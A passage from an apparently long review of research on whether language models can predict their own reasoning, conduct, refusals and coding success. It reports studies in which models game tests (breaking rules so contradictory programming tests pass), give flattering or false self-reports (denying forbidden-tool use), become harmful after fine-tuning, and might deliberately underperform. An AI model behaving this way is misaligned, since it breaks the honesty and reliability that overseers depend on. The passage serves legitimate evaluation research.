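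The researchers also looked for a mechanism in the open-weight model Qwen3-32B. They translated the activations at each layer into a provisional preference for A or B. The preferences under the direct and forecasting prompts began to differ at layer 60, near the end of the network. The researchers then compared the attention patterns at that layer, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token. Attention was more widely spread under the forecasting prompt, where entropy (a measure of spread) was higher by an average of 0.53. Copying the attention pattern from the forecasting run into the direct run reproduced 23.9% of the difference in preference.

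Naphade and colleagues call this "attention diffusion" and conjecture that it makes the model consider the dilemma more broadly, as reasoning would. But a longer prompt also gives the model more tokens to spread its attention over, and broader attention could just make an answer less extreme. The analysis identifies part of the computation that makes the two answers differ. To link that computation to foresight, researchers would have to show that the copied pattern moves the answer towards the eventual verdict even when that verdict is more extreme.

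### How much the reasoning changes

Reasoning often leaves moral verdicts unchanged, as it does refusals, so the answer a model gives without thinking is a hard baseline to beat. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave five models 100 moral scenarios with thinking switched on and off, and took the majority verdict of three runs in each condition. Thinking reversed 1% of verdicts for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5-397B.

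These rates probably understate how much long reasoning can affect verdicts on hard dilemmas. The reasoning was short, averaging 33 tokens per reply for Claude and 84 for GPT-5.5. All five models also agreed on 79 of the 100 scenarios before any had reasoned, whereas Introspect-Bench filters out dilemmas on which models agree.

Results are similar for forecasts of world events, where the questions have a factual answer. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied Eternis-Forecaster 32B, a model trained to answer such questions. One question asks where a rapper charged with a terror offence will have their first court hearing. Most prompts include news articles, and the model gives a short answer with its confidence. The researchers collected ten answers with reasoning and ten that the model was forced to give without any.

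The forced answer matched the most common reasoned answer on 67% of the 302 test questions. It matched on 64% of questions in a second set and 56% in a third, whose prompts included no news articles. Reasoning hardly changed stated confidence. Across the test questions, confidence with and without reasoning had a rank correlation of 0.90, and reasoning did not systematically raise or lower confidence.

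Reasoning mainly made the model more committed to an answer it already favoured. It raised the probability of the leading candidate on about two-thirds of the questions but improved accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it in 4% of cases and ended at the same wrong answer in 72%. Sarfati and colleagues therefore trained a simple classifier to let the model answer at once when its forced answers were concentrated on one candidate. This cut generated tokens by 30–47% with no measurable loss of accuracy.

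Reasoning did not necessarily determine the other 33%, because reasoned answers also vary from run to run. In the 8-billion-parameter version of the model, the share of runs that gave the most common answer ranged from 66% to 30%, depending on the sampling temperature. The fair comparison for the 67% is the rate at which two batches of ten reasoned answers have the same most common answer, which must be below 100%.

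Forced answers involve no self-prediction, so their match rates serve as a baseline. A self-forecast on these questions is useful only if it identifies some of the cases where reasoning will lead to a different answer.

### The standard for a rational forecast

Probability theory says how an ideal forecast should behave as reasoning proceeds. Suppose a reasoner gives a 60% chance that it will finally choose action A. After the next step, its estimate may rise to 80% or fall to 40%. If the two are equally likely, their average is 60%, and the present estimate is consistent with what the reasoner expects. If it expected to reach 75% on average, it should already say 75%. Writing b_t for the estimate at step t and E for an average over everything that might happen next,

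b_t = E[b_(t+1) | everything known at step t].

Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. An ideal reasoner can still change its mind, and can even know which way its estimate will probably move, but it can't expect to revise the estimate upwards or downwards on average. For example, a reasoner at 90% may have a 90% chance of rising to 100% and a 10% chance of falling to zero. The expected change is zero because the unlikely fall is nine times as large as the likely rise.

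This rule applies to forecasts of a fixed outcome, such as the model's final choice or whether its final answer will be right, but not to the answer the model would give if it stopped now. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) make this distinction for mathematical reasoning in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*. They imagine two chains of thought that each have a 50% chance of ending in the right answer. If the model stopped now, its answer would be right 75% of the time in the first chain and 25% in the second. An exact forecast of final success is 50% for both, but as the model keeps reasoning, its current answer should on average get worse in the first chain and better in the second.

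Zhou and colleagues also produced a large gap between forced and final answers in a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. At 90 points where the model already had the right answer, they inserted a sentence into its reasoning that claimed to have found an error and gave a wrong answer instead. When forced to answer immediately afterwards, the model was right in only 32.2% of cases. When allowed to continue reasoning, it finished with the right answer in 93.6% of cases, compared with 94.4% without the false correction. The model usually recovered, so the forced answer was a poor forecast of the final one.

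In the dilemma experiment, if GPT-5.2's immediate answer were already its best estimate of its eventual verdict, p′ and p* would be the same and the forecasting prompt could add nothing. A real advantage for p′ would mean that the model had information about where its reasoning would lead that its immediate answer didn't reflect.

The martingale rule suggests another way to detect hedging. An experimenter could ask for the forecast at the start and again at several points in the reasoning. Hedged early forecasts would tend to move away from 50% as the reasoning went on, so that an initial 60% might end at 75% on average. Honest estimates would show no such trend. But a model that gave 50% at every step would also pass this test, so passing is not enough to show good foresight. For the same reason, the steady confidence of Eternis-Forecaster is not evidence of good foresight. The 8-billion-parameter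 version was steadily overconfident, with average confidence of about 50% and accuracy of about 37%.

### Testing the standard on language models

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether the beliefs that models express while reasoning follow this rule. They fitted a straight line to the relation between a belief and its next change,

b_posterior − b_prior = β₀ + M × b_prior + error,

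where the slope M is the Martingale Score. If the expected change is zero at every starting belief, then changes cannot be correlated with the starting belief, and M must be zero apart from sampling error. A positive M means that high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones. With M = 0.10, a belief of 80% gains on average 5 points more than a belief of 30%.

The researchers asked six models to forecast the answers to questions from the websites Metaculus and Polymarket, judge contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decide whether to accept scientific papers given their reviews. They used three system prompts, one of which told the models to question their own beliefs. M was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, question type and prompt that used chain of thought. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for contested opinions. Each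 of these values is the slope for a single step of reasoning. If a slope of 0.10 held for five steps, two beliefs that started 20 points apart would end 32 points apart.

He and colleagues call the pattern "belief entrenchment", since the models appear to reason in favour of what they already believe. A positive slope could also mean that the models start out too cautious and reasoning corrects this. On the forecasting questions, combinations with a score further from zero tended to be less accurate, as measured by Brier scores, which supports entrenchment. For paper decisions, He and colleagues found no such relation, and they suggest that acceptance decisions are too noisy to serve as a standard of truth.

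The main weakness is the measure of belief. GPT-4o, rather than the reasoning models themselves, estimated the probability after each step. It received all the steps together, so later steps may have influenced the beliefs it assigned to earlier ones. Other judges agreed with it fairly well, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.78 for three language models and 0.72 and 0.88 for two people. Random misreadings are unlikely to explain the result, because a starting belief that the judge read too high would usually be followed by an apparent fall, which pushes M below zero. But a consistent bias in how judges react to one-sided arguments would produce a positive M even if the model's starting belief did not predict how its belief later changed.

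DeepSeek R1, the only model in the test that its developer had trained for long reasoning, had significantly less entrenchment than the others, but one model is too few to show that such training is the cause. The other models' entrenchment matters for the dilemma experiment because it is the opposite of hedging. If reasoning usually moves a model further towards the side it already favours, a good forecaster would make the immediate answer more extreme, and pulling it towards 50% would make the forecast worse. GPT-5.2's individual values of p and p* would show whether it behaves this way on ethical dilemmas.

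When the answers are single letters, the experimenter can read the model's probabilities directly, without a judge. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same commonsense question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in its context. Under the martingale rule, the average probability of each option should stay constant along the sequence. These averages drifted for roughly the first five answers and then settled. Stable averages are necessary for a martingale but don't prove that the sequence is one. The model was also repeating answers rather than reasoning towards an answer.

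Kim and colleagues removed most of the early drift by first showing the model five answers it had given to the same question in separate runs. Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, found something similar when they asked models to describe in words the range of answers they might give. Even reasoning models did this poorly from the question alone, but they could summarize the range faithfully once the researchers showed them a sample of their own answers. Both methods require running the model several times to collect its answers, so forecasting this way can't save the computation that reasoning takes.

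## Predicting one's own conduct

People who deploy a model want to know not only what it will choose in a single dilemma but also how often it will do something, such as give in to a user who wrongly insists that its answer is mistaken. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict such rates and compared the predictions with the models' behaviour. Their nine evaluations cover demographic bias, sycophancy, factual knowledge, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), lying under pressure, use of forbidden tools, two aspects of how models act as an airline's customer service agent, and harmful acts such as blackmail.

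Blandfort and Pawar compared fifteen ways of predicting what AI models would do. Their test had twelve entries. Six were small and mid-sized models, and the other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each entered once without reasoning and once with low reasoning effort.

### Conditions, noise ceilings and controls

Each evaluation has many conditions, each with its own measured rate. In the sycophancy test, a condition is one of 57 academic subjects. The model answers 20 multiple-choice questions on the subject, and after each correct answer a user insists that a different option is right. The rate is the share of correct answers that the model abandons. For a self-report, the model reads a description of the situation and predicts in how many of 100 such cases it would change its answer.

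The score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates across conditions. A model can score well by predicting higher rates where the behaviour is more common, even if every prediction is too low. A model that predicts the same rate everywhere scores zero. Llama 3.3 70B did this on sycophancy, predicting 0% for every subject.

Even a perfect forecaster would not reach a correlation of 1, because a rate measured on 20 questions is partly due to chance. Blandfort and Pawar therefore compute a noise ceiling for each model on each evaluation. They simulate pairs of repeated measurements from the observed rates and take the square root of the correlation between the paired measurements. If this correlation is 0.64, the ceiling is 0.8. They drop cases where the correlation is below 0.5 because there is too little stable behaviour to predict.

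A model could still score well by using general knowledge, for example that AI assistants give in more easily on some subjects than on others. Several controls therefore replace the model's prediction about itself with another prediction. One asks the model about "capable AI agents in general" instead of "you". Another uses other models' predictions about themselves to predict the target model's behaviour. In a third, Claude Sonnet 4 reads the target's past record and predicts the rest. The last uses the average measured behaviour of the other models as the prediction.

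### Forecasts that fit any assistant

| Information | Whose forecast, and about whom | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model, about itself | +0.04 |
| Description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| The model's record on other conditions | The model, about itself | +0.19 |
| The model's record on other conditions | Claude Sonnet 4, about the model | +0.28 |
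| The exact test items | The model, about itself | +0.24 |
| The exact test items | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| The exact test items | Other models, about themselves (averaged) | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | No forecast; the average is used directly | +0.53 |

Models predicted their own conduct much better when they saw the exact items, but they did no better when asked about themselves than when asked for a general prediction (difference −0.03, 95% interval −0.10 to +0.03). The record of past behaviour also helped an outside reader more than it helped the model.

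The +0.35 for other models' answers makes the case against self-knowledge look stronger than it is, because averaging several forecasts cancels some of their errors. A fairer comparison scores each model's answers separately against every model's behaviour. On that comparison, a model's answers correlated at +0.27 with its own behaviour and at +0.25 with that of other models. The +0.53 shows how much of their behaviour the models share, but it isn't a fair benchmark for self-knowledge because it requires measuring other models on the same conditions.

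Self-predictions may still contain some information specific to the model. After Blandfort and Pawar removed what the other models' average behaviour could explain, self-predictions from the exact items still correlated with the model's conduct at +0.12. When models predicted the scores of other, named models, their answers fitted their own behaviour (+0.28) better than the named model's (+0.21). Reading an item apparently triggers the model's own way of handling it, which then affects its prediction about any model. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly interprets earlier self-prediction results, including the cross-training test, as evidence that a model has privileged access to its own learned abstractions, which does not show that it is aware of its own processing.

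A model's failure to predict its own conduct means more when more of that conduct is specific to the model. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the share of stable variation that is model-specific as 1 − (r/c)², where r is the correlation of the model's rates with the other models' average and c is the noise ceiling. The share is about 0.04 for factual knowledge, because the models find the same subjects hard, about 0.10 for reward hacking, and about 0.97 for breaking the airline's rules. But in the agent tests, the model sees only the opening state of an interaction that may run for dozens of steps, so poor forecasts there may reflect the difficulty of foreseeing a long conversation.

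The demographic bias test largely avoids both problems. Its model-specific share is 0.76, and each decision is a short reply to a prompt that the model sees in full. The correlation was +0.26 for self-predictions, +0.26 for predictions about AI agents in general and +0.29 for other models' answers. This is probably the study's strongest evidence against self-knowledge, although five of the twelve entries dropped out because their measured bias was too noisy.

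Larger models showed no clear gain in self-knowledge. On the four evaluations suitable for this comparison, self-reports from the frontier models scored 0.02 higher than those from the smaller models (interval −0.12 to +0.17), so a modest gain remains possible. Reasoning improved self-predictions from the exact items by 0.06 for GPT-5.5 and 0.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but it improved their predictions about AI agents in general more, by 0.26 and 0.28 respectively. Reasoning slightly lowered both scores for Claude Sonnet 5.

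### Why the answers are flattering

Asking about "you" did change the rates that models predicted. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models predicted rates for themselves that were 15 percentage points lower than for AI agents in general. The gap was 9 points when models saw the exact items. On factual knowledge, where a high rate is good, models that saw only the description predicted a rate 7 points higher for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results.

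A flattering forecast can be the more accurate one. For reward hacking, predictions about AI agents in general were 31 points too high, while self-reports were 2 points too low. On the test of forbidden tools, however, self-reports were 42 points too low, and every model gave nearly the same denial in every condition.

One explanation is that models treat the question as one about policy. Changing only the subject of the final question from "you" to a typical assistant reduced the share of answers that were exactly zero from 72% to 49%. Models tended to answer the first wording with statements such as "I would not" and the second with estimates of frequency. Blandfort and Pawar also tried a survey technique in which the model says how many behaviours on a list it would engage in, but not which ones. On average, these answers had no predictive value, so letting models avoid open admissions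 was not enough to reveal any hidden self-knowledge.

In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) found that a model's denial that it would take a shortcut is little evidence that it won't. They gave seven models 200 workplace dilemmas each, with a choice between an honest option and a shortcut such as skipping a failing test. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 never chose the shortcut. The models then worked on programming tasks in which one test contradicted the specification, so they could pass every test only by breaking a rule. The two Claude models never did so in 240 attempts, but GPT-5.6 did in 103 of 120 and Kimi K3 in 83 of 120.

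These models had made the same choices in the dilemmas, so nobody could have predicted from those choices which models would cheat. But Ozer and Nti did not ask the models to forecast their behaviour on the programming tasks, and the tasks left some doubt about which instruction took priority. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the specification took priority and that the model should report the conflict, no model cheated in 280 further attempts. The denials may have been accurate for the dilemmas but uninformative about the programming tasks.

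Models' self-descriptions can be informative when the models differ a great deal. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, which made the models more harmful in general. The researchers then partly reversed the change with correct examples. Across 15 models, self-rated and measured harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79.

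That result is compatible with the weak forecasts that Blandfort and Pawar found. Vaugrante and colleagues compared overall ratings across models, some of which they had drastically altered through training, whereas Blandfort and Pawar asked in which situations a given model would misbehave. The ratings were also too favourable in one group. After the corrective training, the trivia models had an average harmfulness of 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1 but rated themselves at 0.14. The two numbers come from different tests, so the gap is only a rough estimate of the error. A model that training has made harmful may also describe itself as harmful because it now gives harmful-sounding answers to most questions, without drawing on any knowledge of its behaviour.

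### Training that moves its own target

If models don't know their own tendencies, developers could try to teach them to predict what they will do. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of how often each model had answered "yes" to families of questions about behaviour. They then tested how well each model predicted the difference between how often it affirmed a behaviour when that meant answering "yes" and how often it did so when that meant answering "no". For Llama 3.3 70B, the correlation between predicted and actual differences rose from 0.46 to 0.93.

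But the same training changed the behaviour being predicted, moving Llama's actual difference by 0.27, compared with 0.05 for Gemma-4-31B. A developer who checks predictions only against the old records may therefore mistake the new model's knowledge of its predecessor for self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the trained Llama partly describes the model it used to be. Their table does not clearly support this, since the correlation is 0.93 with Llama's new behaviour and 0.74 with its old behaviour. Only Qwen2.5-72B clearly fits its old behaviour better, with a correlation of 0.95, compared with 0.85 for its new behaviour.

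Training can also make a model easier for anyone to predict. On the demographic bias test, the correlation between Llama's self-reports and its behaviour rose by 0.22 after training. The correlation between its behaviour and the other models' average, which contains no information from Llama, rose by 0.13. The training had made Llama more typical, so only the remaining gain of 0.09 might reflect self-knowledge.

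Work by Guo and colleagues on changing behaviour suggests a partial remedy. In experiments on multiple-choice questions with hints, a model's statements matched its current behaviour when about 70% or more of the training labels agreed with that behaviour. When 60% or less agreed, the statements became inaccurate about both the old and the new behaviour. When they also mixed in other training, such as empathetic dialogues that increase sycophancy, the statements still matched the altered behaviour better than the original. But each model learned about only one kind of cue, so the method may not extend to conduct in general.

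Blandfort and Pawar tested for such an extension by repeating Binder and colleagues' training, in which a model learns to predict a property of its next response. Llama's accuracy on new prompts rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the average correlation for self-reports about its conduct rose only from +0.18 to +0.19. Three other models showed the same pattern. The researchers' explanation, which resembles the self-simulation conjecture, is that training can connect a report to a response that a single pass already represents, but perhaps no single pass represents how often a model does something across many situations.

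Reading a model's activations instead of its words has not yet solved the problem. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to avoid five ingredients in recipes. A probe of its activations predicted whether the model would avoid a given ingredient with 83.8% accuracy. The model's self-report was more accurate, at 87.8%, while predicting from the usual avoidance rate for each ingredient gave 77.4%. The self-report was therefore useful for a narrow habit that the model had just learned.

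Karvonen and colleagues tested a wider range of behaviour by giving an outside predictor three tools that translate activations into text or labelled features. None of the tools improved its forecasts of how a prompt edit would change a model's behaviour. Their output often included both the edited concept and the behaviour, but hardly ever a causal link between them.

### Forecasting refusals

Models appear to be much better at predicting their own refusals. For *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) wrote 300 requests on ten sensitive topics. The requests ranged from clearly safe to clearly harmful, and each had three phrasings. Four models predicted whether they would refuse and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Gondil then sent each request in a fresh conversation, where the model could not see its prediction, and counted partial refusals as refusals.

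Gondil scored the forecasts with signal detection theory, a method from psychology that separates the ability to tell two cases apart from a preference for one answer. The hit rate is the share of actual refusals that the model predicted, and the false alarm rate is the share of answered requests for which it wrongly predicted a refusal. With z as the function that converts a share into standard deviations of a normal curve,

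d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)].

A model with a hit rate of 93.3% and a false alarm rate of 6.7% has a sensitivity d′ of 3.0. Its criterion c is zero, which means it has no bias toward either prediction. A negative criterion means the model tends to predict refusal.

| Model | d′ | Criterion | Accuracy | Calibration error (ECE) | Accuracy at confidence 5 | Share of forecasts at confidence 5 |
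|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.51 | −0.42 | 93.0% | 0.048 | 96.4% | 65.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.25 | +0.33 | 95.7% | 0.017 | 98.3% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.40 | +0.18 | 88.9% | 0.095 | 89.8% | 87.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.29 | −0.86 | 80.0% | 0.216 | 76.3% | 79.1% |

Llama distinguished the two kinds of request about as well as the Claude models, but it was less accurate because it predicted refusal too often. Its figures imply that it wrongly predicted refusal for about 22% of the requests it complied with. This could be another case of flattery, since a safe assistant would refuse a dangerous request. Claude Sonnet 4 had the same tendency, with 60 false predictions of refusal and only three missed refusals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 predicted refusal slightly too rarely.

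High confidence helped identify correct forecasts only for some models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right in 98.3% of its most confident forecasts, so Gondil suggests sending its less confident cases to people. Llama was less accurate at its highest confidence than overall, and GPT-5.2 made 80% of its errors at its highest confidence.

Accuracy fell to between 56% and 79% on requests that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. Much of this drop comes from the study's design. Each model gave one response to each of three phrasings, so a mixed request had either one refusal or two, and a forecaster that made the same prediction for all three could be right at most two times in three. The design also largely explains why Gondil found almost no requests with a refusal rate between 40% and 60%, so that finding is weak evidence that models are rarely evenly split between refusing and answering.

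### Would an outsider have done as well?

Gondil reports no outside predictor, but a very simple one might have come close to the models' accuracy. The models refused 0.3% of requests at the middle level of harm and 57% at the level above. If they never refused requests at the two safest levels and always refused those at the most harmful level, which is a guess, a rule that predicts refusal for the top two levels would be right about 93% of the time. That would match Claude Sonnet 4 and beat GPT-5.2 and Llama. The calculation shows that high accuracy on these requests does not require self-knowledge.

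*I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2023) trained separate classifiers to predict from the prompt alone whether ChatGPT would refuse. This was harder than recognising a refusal in a finished response, where the best classifier reached 96.5% accuracy. The strongest clues in the prompts included insulting adjectives and the names of demographic groups. Researchers could test whether a model has privileged access to its own refusals by comparing its forecasts with those of a classifier trained on its past refusals.

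A different task provides some evidence of such access. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers helped outside predictors of its behaviour more than explanations by models from other families did. But the model already has its answer when it writes these explanations, so they are not forecasts. The comparison also did not include a close relative of the model.

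Refusals may be easier to predict because a forecaster sees the whole request and has to predict only one decision. Developers also train models explicitly on which requests to refuse, and many cases are obvious. The accuracies in Gondil's study therefore can't be compared directly with the correlations of Blandfort and Pawar, who asked how a rate varies between situations that may look similar.

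Timing is another likely reason, because a model that doesn't reason first must commit to refusing or complying in its opening words, such as "Sorry" or "Sure". *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) describes a way to estimate the chance of a refusal without generating the response, by adding up the probabilities of typical refusal openings at the first token. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) examined a probe that predicted when Qwen3-1.7B would decline to answer. The ten tokens most closely associated with the probe's signal were all versions of "as", and the model's refusals usually began "As of my knowledge cutoff". The probe therefore detected the upcoming opening words rather than a general representation of what the model knows.

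In reasoning models, the chain of thought can determine whether the model refuses. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) gave four such models 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts. They collected five chains of thought for each prompt and five responses from each chain. The models refused some prompts every time. On others, whether they refused varied between chains but hardly at all between responses from the same chain.

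A small difference in how the reasoning began could determine whether a model complied. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B was asked for instructions on identity theft. When its reasoning began with the thought that someone was asking how to do this, it refused in all 15 continuations. When its reasoning began with the model itself trying to work out how someone might do it, it complied almost completely. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome took shape more gradually over the chain of thought. Yamaguchi and colleagues chose these prompts because the chain of thought affected the outcome, so the prompts are not typical. But on such prompts, a forecast made before the reasoning starts can at best give a probability.

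## Predicting success on programming tasks

A program either passes its tests or fails them, so a forecast of success on a programming task can be checked against a clear result. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to forecast their success on short tasks, paid contracts and long tasks with many steps. The newest models they tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from the second half of 2025.

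### Before a single attempt

The short tasks were the 1,140 Python coding problems in BigCodeBench. The model read each problem and replied only with a percentage, its estimated chance of solving the problem in one attempt. The researchers warned it in the prompt that failing after predicting success would be "a very costly mistake". The model wrote the code separately, and the researchers checked whether it worked.

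Barkan and colleagues turned reasoning off both when the models made their forecasts and when they wrote the code, so that no model could solve the problem before forecasting. The experiment therefore measures how well models predict the success of code they write without reasoning, not how well they predict where their reasoning would lead.

Every model was overconfident despite the warning. Most could still rank the problems better than chance, giving higher probabilities to those they went on to solve. The researchers then ordered the Llama, GPT and Claude models within each family by general capability. Only the Claude models predicted their success better as capability increased. Their overconfidence fell with each step up, and their AUROC tended to rise, but most of them still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

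The fall in overconfidence is less impressive because the researchers measured capability by averaging scores on four benchmarks, including BigCodeBench. A model that solves more BigCodeBench problems gets a higher capability score and, if its forecasts stay the same, a smaller gap between its forecasts and its success rate. The rise in AUROC is better evidence that the newer Claude models were better at predicting which problems they could solve, because a higher success rate does not automatically raise AUROC.

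### Contracts that cost money to fail

In the second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model a series of nine contracts. A contract paid $1 for correct code and cost $1 for incorrect code. For each one, the model estimated its chance of success and accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and learned the result. All earlier contracts, decisions and results stayed in its context, so it could learn from its failures.

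The researchers built the contracts from 271 BigCodeBench problems that all the tested models had solved and 193 that all had failed. They adjusted the problems slightly for GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later. They used all 512 (2⁹) possible sequences of nine solvable or unsolvable contracts, so half the contracts were solvable, and earlier results did not help predict whether the next one would be. A model could learn only to be more cautious in general, or to recognise the kinds of problem it fails.

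If a model accepts a contract with a probability p of success, its expected profit in dollars is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 1 = 2p − 1.

At the true average success rate of 50%, accepting contracts earns nothing on average. A model that predicts a 75% chance of success accepts them anyway, because its predicted earnings are 50 cents per contract. A perfect forecaster would accept only the solvable half and earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

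GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or its acceptance rate over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) was accepting about half the time, and its profit rose. Its AUROC did not improve, so it had become more cautious without getting better at distinguishing problems it would solve from those it would fail.

A model can raise its profit just by being more cautious. Half the contracts are solvable, so the average profit in dollars is half the share of solvable contracts that the model accepts minus half the share of unsolvable ones. A model that accepts 95% of the solvable contracts and 85% of the unsolvable ones earns 5 cents per contract offered. If it demanded more confidence before accepting, those shares might fall to 70% and 30%, and it would earn 20 cents with the same forecasts.

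The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the ninth contract, mainly because they accepted fewer contracts. Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models, and several smaller models became worse at ranking the problems. Every model remained somewhat overconfident. Some of the caution may also have come from the instructions, which stated that a failed contract "indicates that you were overconfident". But every model received the same instructions, and GPT-4.1 barely responded to them.

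### Rational decisions from inflated forecasts

A model might state one probability and decide on some other basis. To check, Barkan and colleagues grouped the decisions by how much money the model had at the time and looked for the threshold in stated probability that best separated accepted from declined contracts. These thresholds correctly predicted nearly all of every model's decisions. The researchers conclude that the models decided approximately rationally given their forecasts, and that the poor results came from the forecasts being too high.

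They also used the thresholds to work out how much the models valued money. At the threshold p_T, a rational agent is indifferent between accepting and declining, so with wealth w and a utility function u,

p_T × u(w + 1) + (1 − p_T) × u(w − 1) = u(w).

Suppose a model with no money accepts a task only when its chance of success is above 70%. If its utility function u has u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, then 0.7 + 0.3 × u(−1) = 0, so u(−1) is about −2.33. Losing a dollar therefore lowers the model's utility more than twice as much as gaining one raises it. An agent that maximised its expected profit would have a threshold of 50%. Every model was risk-averse by this measure.

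The test of rationality is weaker than it sounds. Barkan and colleagues also required that utility rise with wealth, but the equation guarantees this for any threshold between 0 and 1. A model that accepts almost every contract also fits a threshold almost automatically. And because the models wrote the probability just before the decision, they may have made the decision fit the number.

A model could also appear averse to risk in this analysis because it has learned to discount its own forecasts. If its stated 75% corresponds to a true chance of 50%, then 75% is the right threshold for a model that cares only about profit. Either way, a model whose forecasts are too high will take on work it can't do, and if it deliberately aimed for a low score, it would score lower than it intended.

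### Forecasts in the middle of the work

The third experiment allowed reasoning, because the tasks were too long for a model to solve without it. They came from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent must fix issues in software projects by changing the code. The agent could make up to 70 tool calls, such as commands to read a file or run a program. After each call, it estimated its chance of eventually fixing the issue. Barkan and colleagues tested five OpenAI and five Claude models on 499 of the 500 tasks.

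The Claude Sonnet models all grew more overconfident as they worked, although the researchers had expected forecasts to improve as the models became familiar with each task. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first because they quickly became confident on tasks they would solve, then fell below its starting value as their confidence gradually rose on tasks they would fail. Several models recovered when asked, after submitting their work, how likely it was to be correct.

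All the OpenAI models except GPT-5.1 with reasoning got better at ranking the tasks as they worked. But only four of the ten models overall ranked the tasks significantly better after finishing than after the first call.

The reasoning models did no better than the others on either overconfidence or ranking, and some did worse. The researchers had expected reasoning training to make models better at noticing and correcting their mistakes. They tested o1, GPT-5.1 at medium effort, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4.5 with at most 4,096 reasoning tokens, so the result doesn't show what longer reasoning or later models could do.

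### Before, during and after the task

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts made at different times on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set whose solutions change 107 lines of code on average. For each of three models from late 2025, one copy worked on the task while another made the forecasts.

Before the task, the forecaster could read the project's code but not run or change it. During the task, it read a record of the work at three points. Afterwards, it reviewed the proposed code change, called a patch. In a second kind of review, it was prompted to look for bugs before giving a probability. Each table cell gives overconfidence in percentage points, then AUROC.

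| Time of forecast | GPT-5.2-Codex (solved 35%) | Gemini 3 Pro (solved 22%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (solved 27%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the task | +35; 0.62 | +77; 0.53 | +37; 0.64 |
| A quarter of the way | +32; 0.53 | +65; 0.49 | +31; 0.62 |
| Halfway | +28; 0.51 | +58; 0.64 | +10; 0.52 |
| Three quarters of the way | +12; 0.53 | +45; 0.64 | −10; 0.52 |
| After, ordinary review | +39; 0.58 | +55; 0.51 | +34; 0.55 |
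| After, search for bugs | +26; 0.55 | +40; 0.57 | +20; 0.64 |

Before starting, Gemini predicted a 99% chance of success on average, which left almost no room to rank the tasks. None of the three models' forecasts before or after the task had a Brier score as good as 0.25, the score from always predicting 50%. Claude's forecasts after searching for bugs came closest, at 0.26.

All three models ranked the tasks slightly better before the work than in the ordinary review afterwards, although the reviewer had more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. On a task in the web browser qutebrowser, the advance forecast was 45%, because the solution depended on the exact name of a setting that the model could not look up. The reviewer then gave a sensible-looking patch an 82% chance of success, but it failed. With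 only 22 to 35 successes per model, however, the differences could easily be due to chance. Even if the three comparisons were independent, the advance forecast would come out ahead in all of them by chance one time in eight.

Confidence usually fell during the work, which brought the average closer to the actual success rate. But it fell about as much on tasks that would succeed as on tasks that would fail. At the three-quarter mark, Claude's forecast was 10 points too low, and its ranking of which attempts were more likely to succeed was close to guessing.

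Barkan and colleagues saw the opposite in the Claude Sonnet models, whose confidence rose. The results may differ because the agent in their experiment judged its own unfinished work, whereas Kaddour and colleagues had a second copy read the record and told it to look for "signs of confusion". The models and tasks also differed, so the two studies can't show whether a model is more optimistic about work it is still doing.

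### What asking for bugs changes

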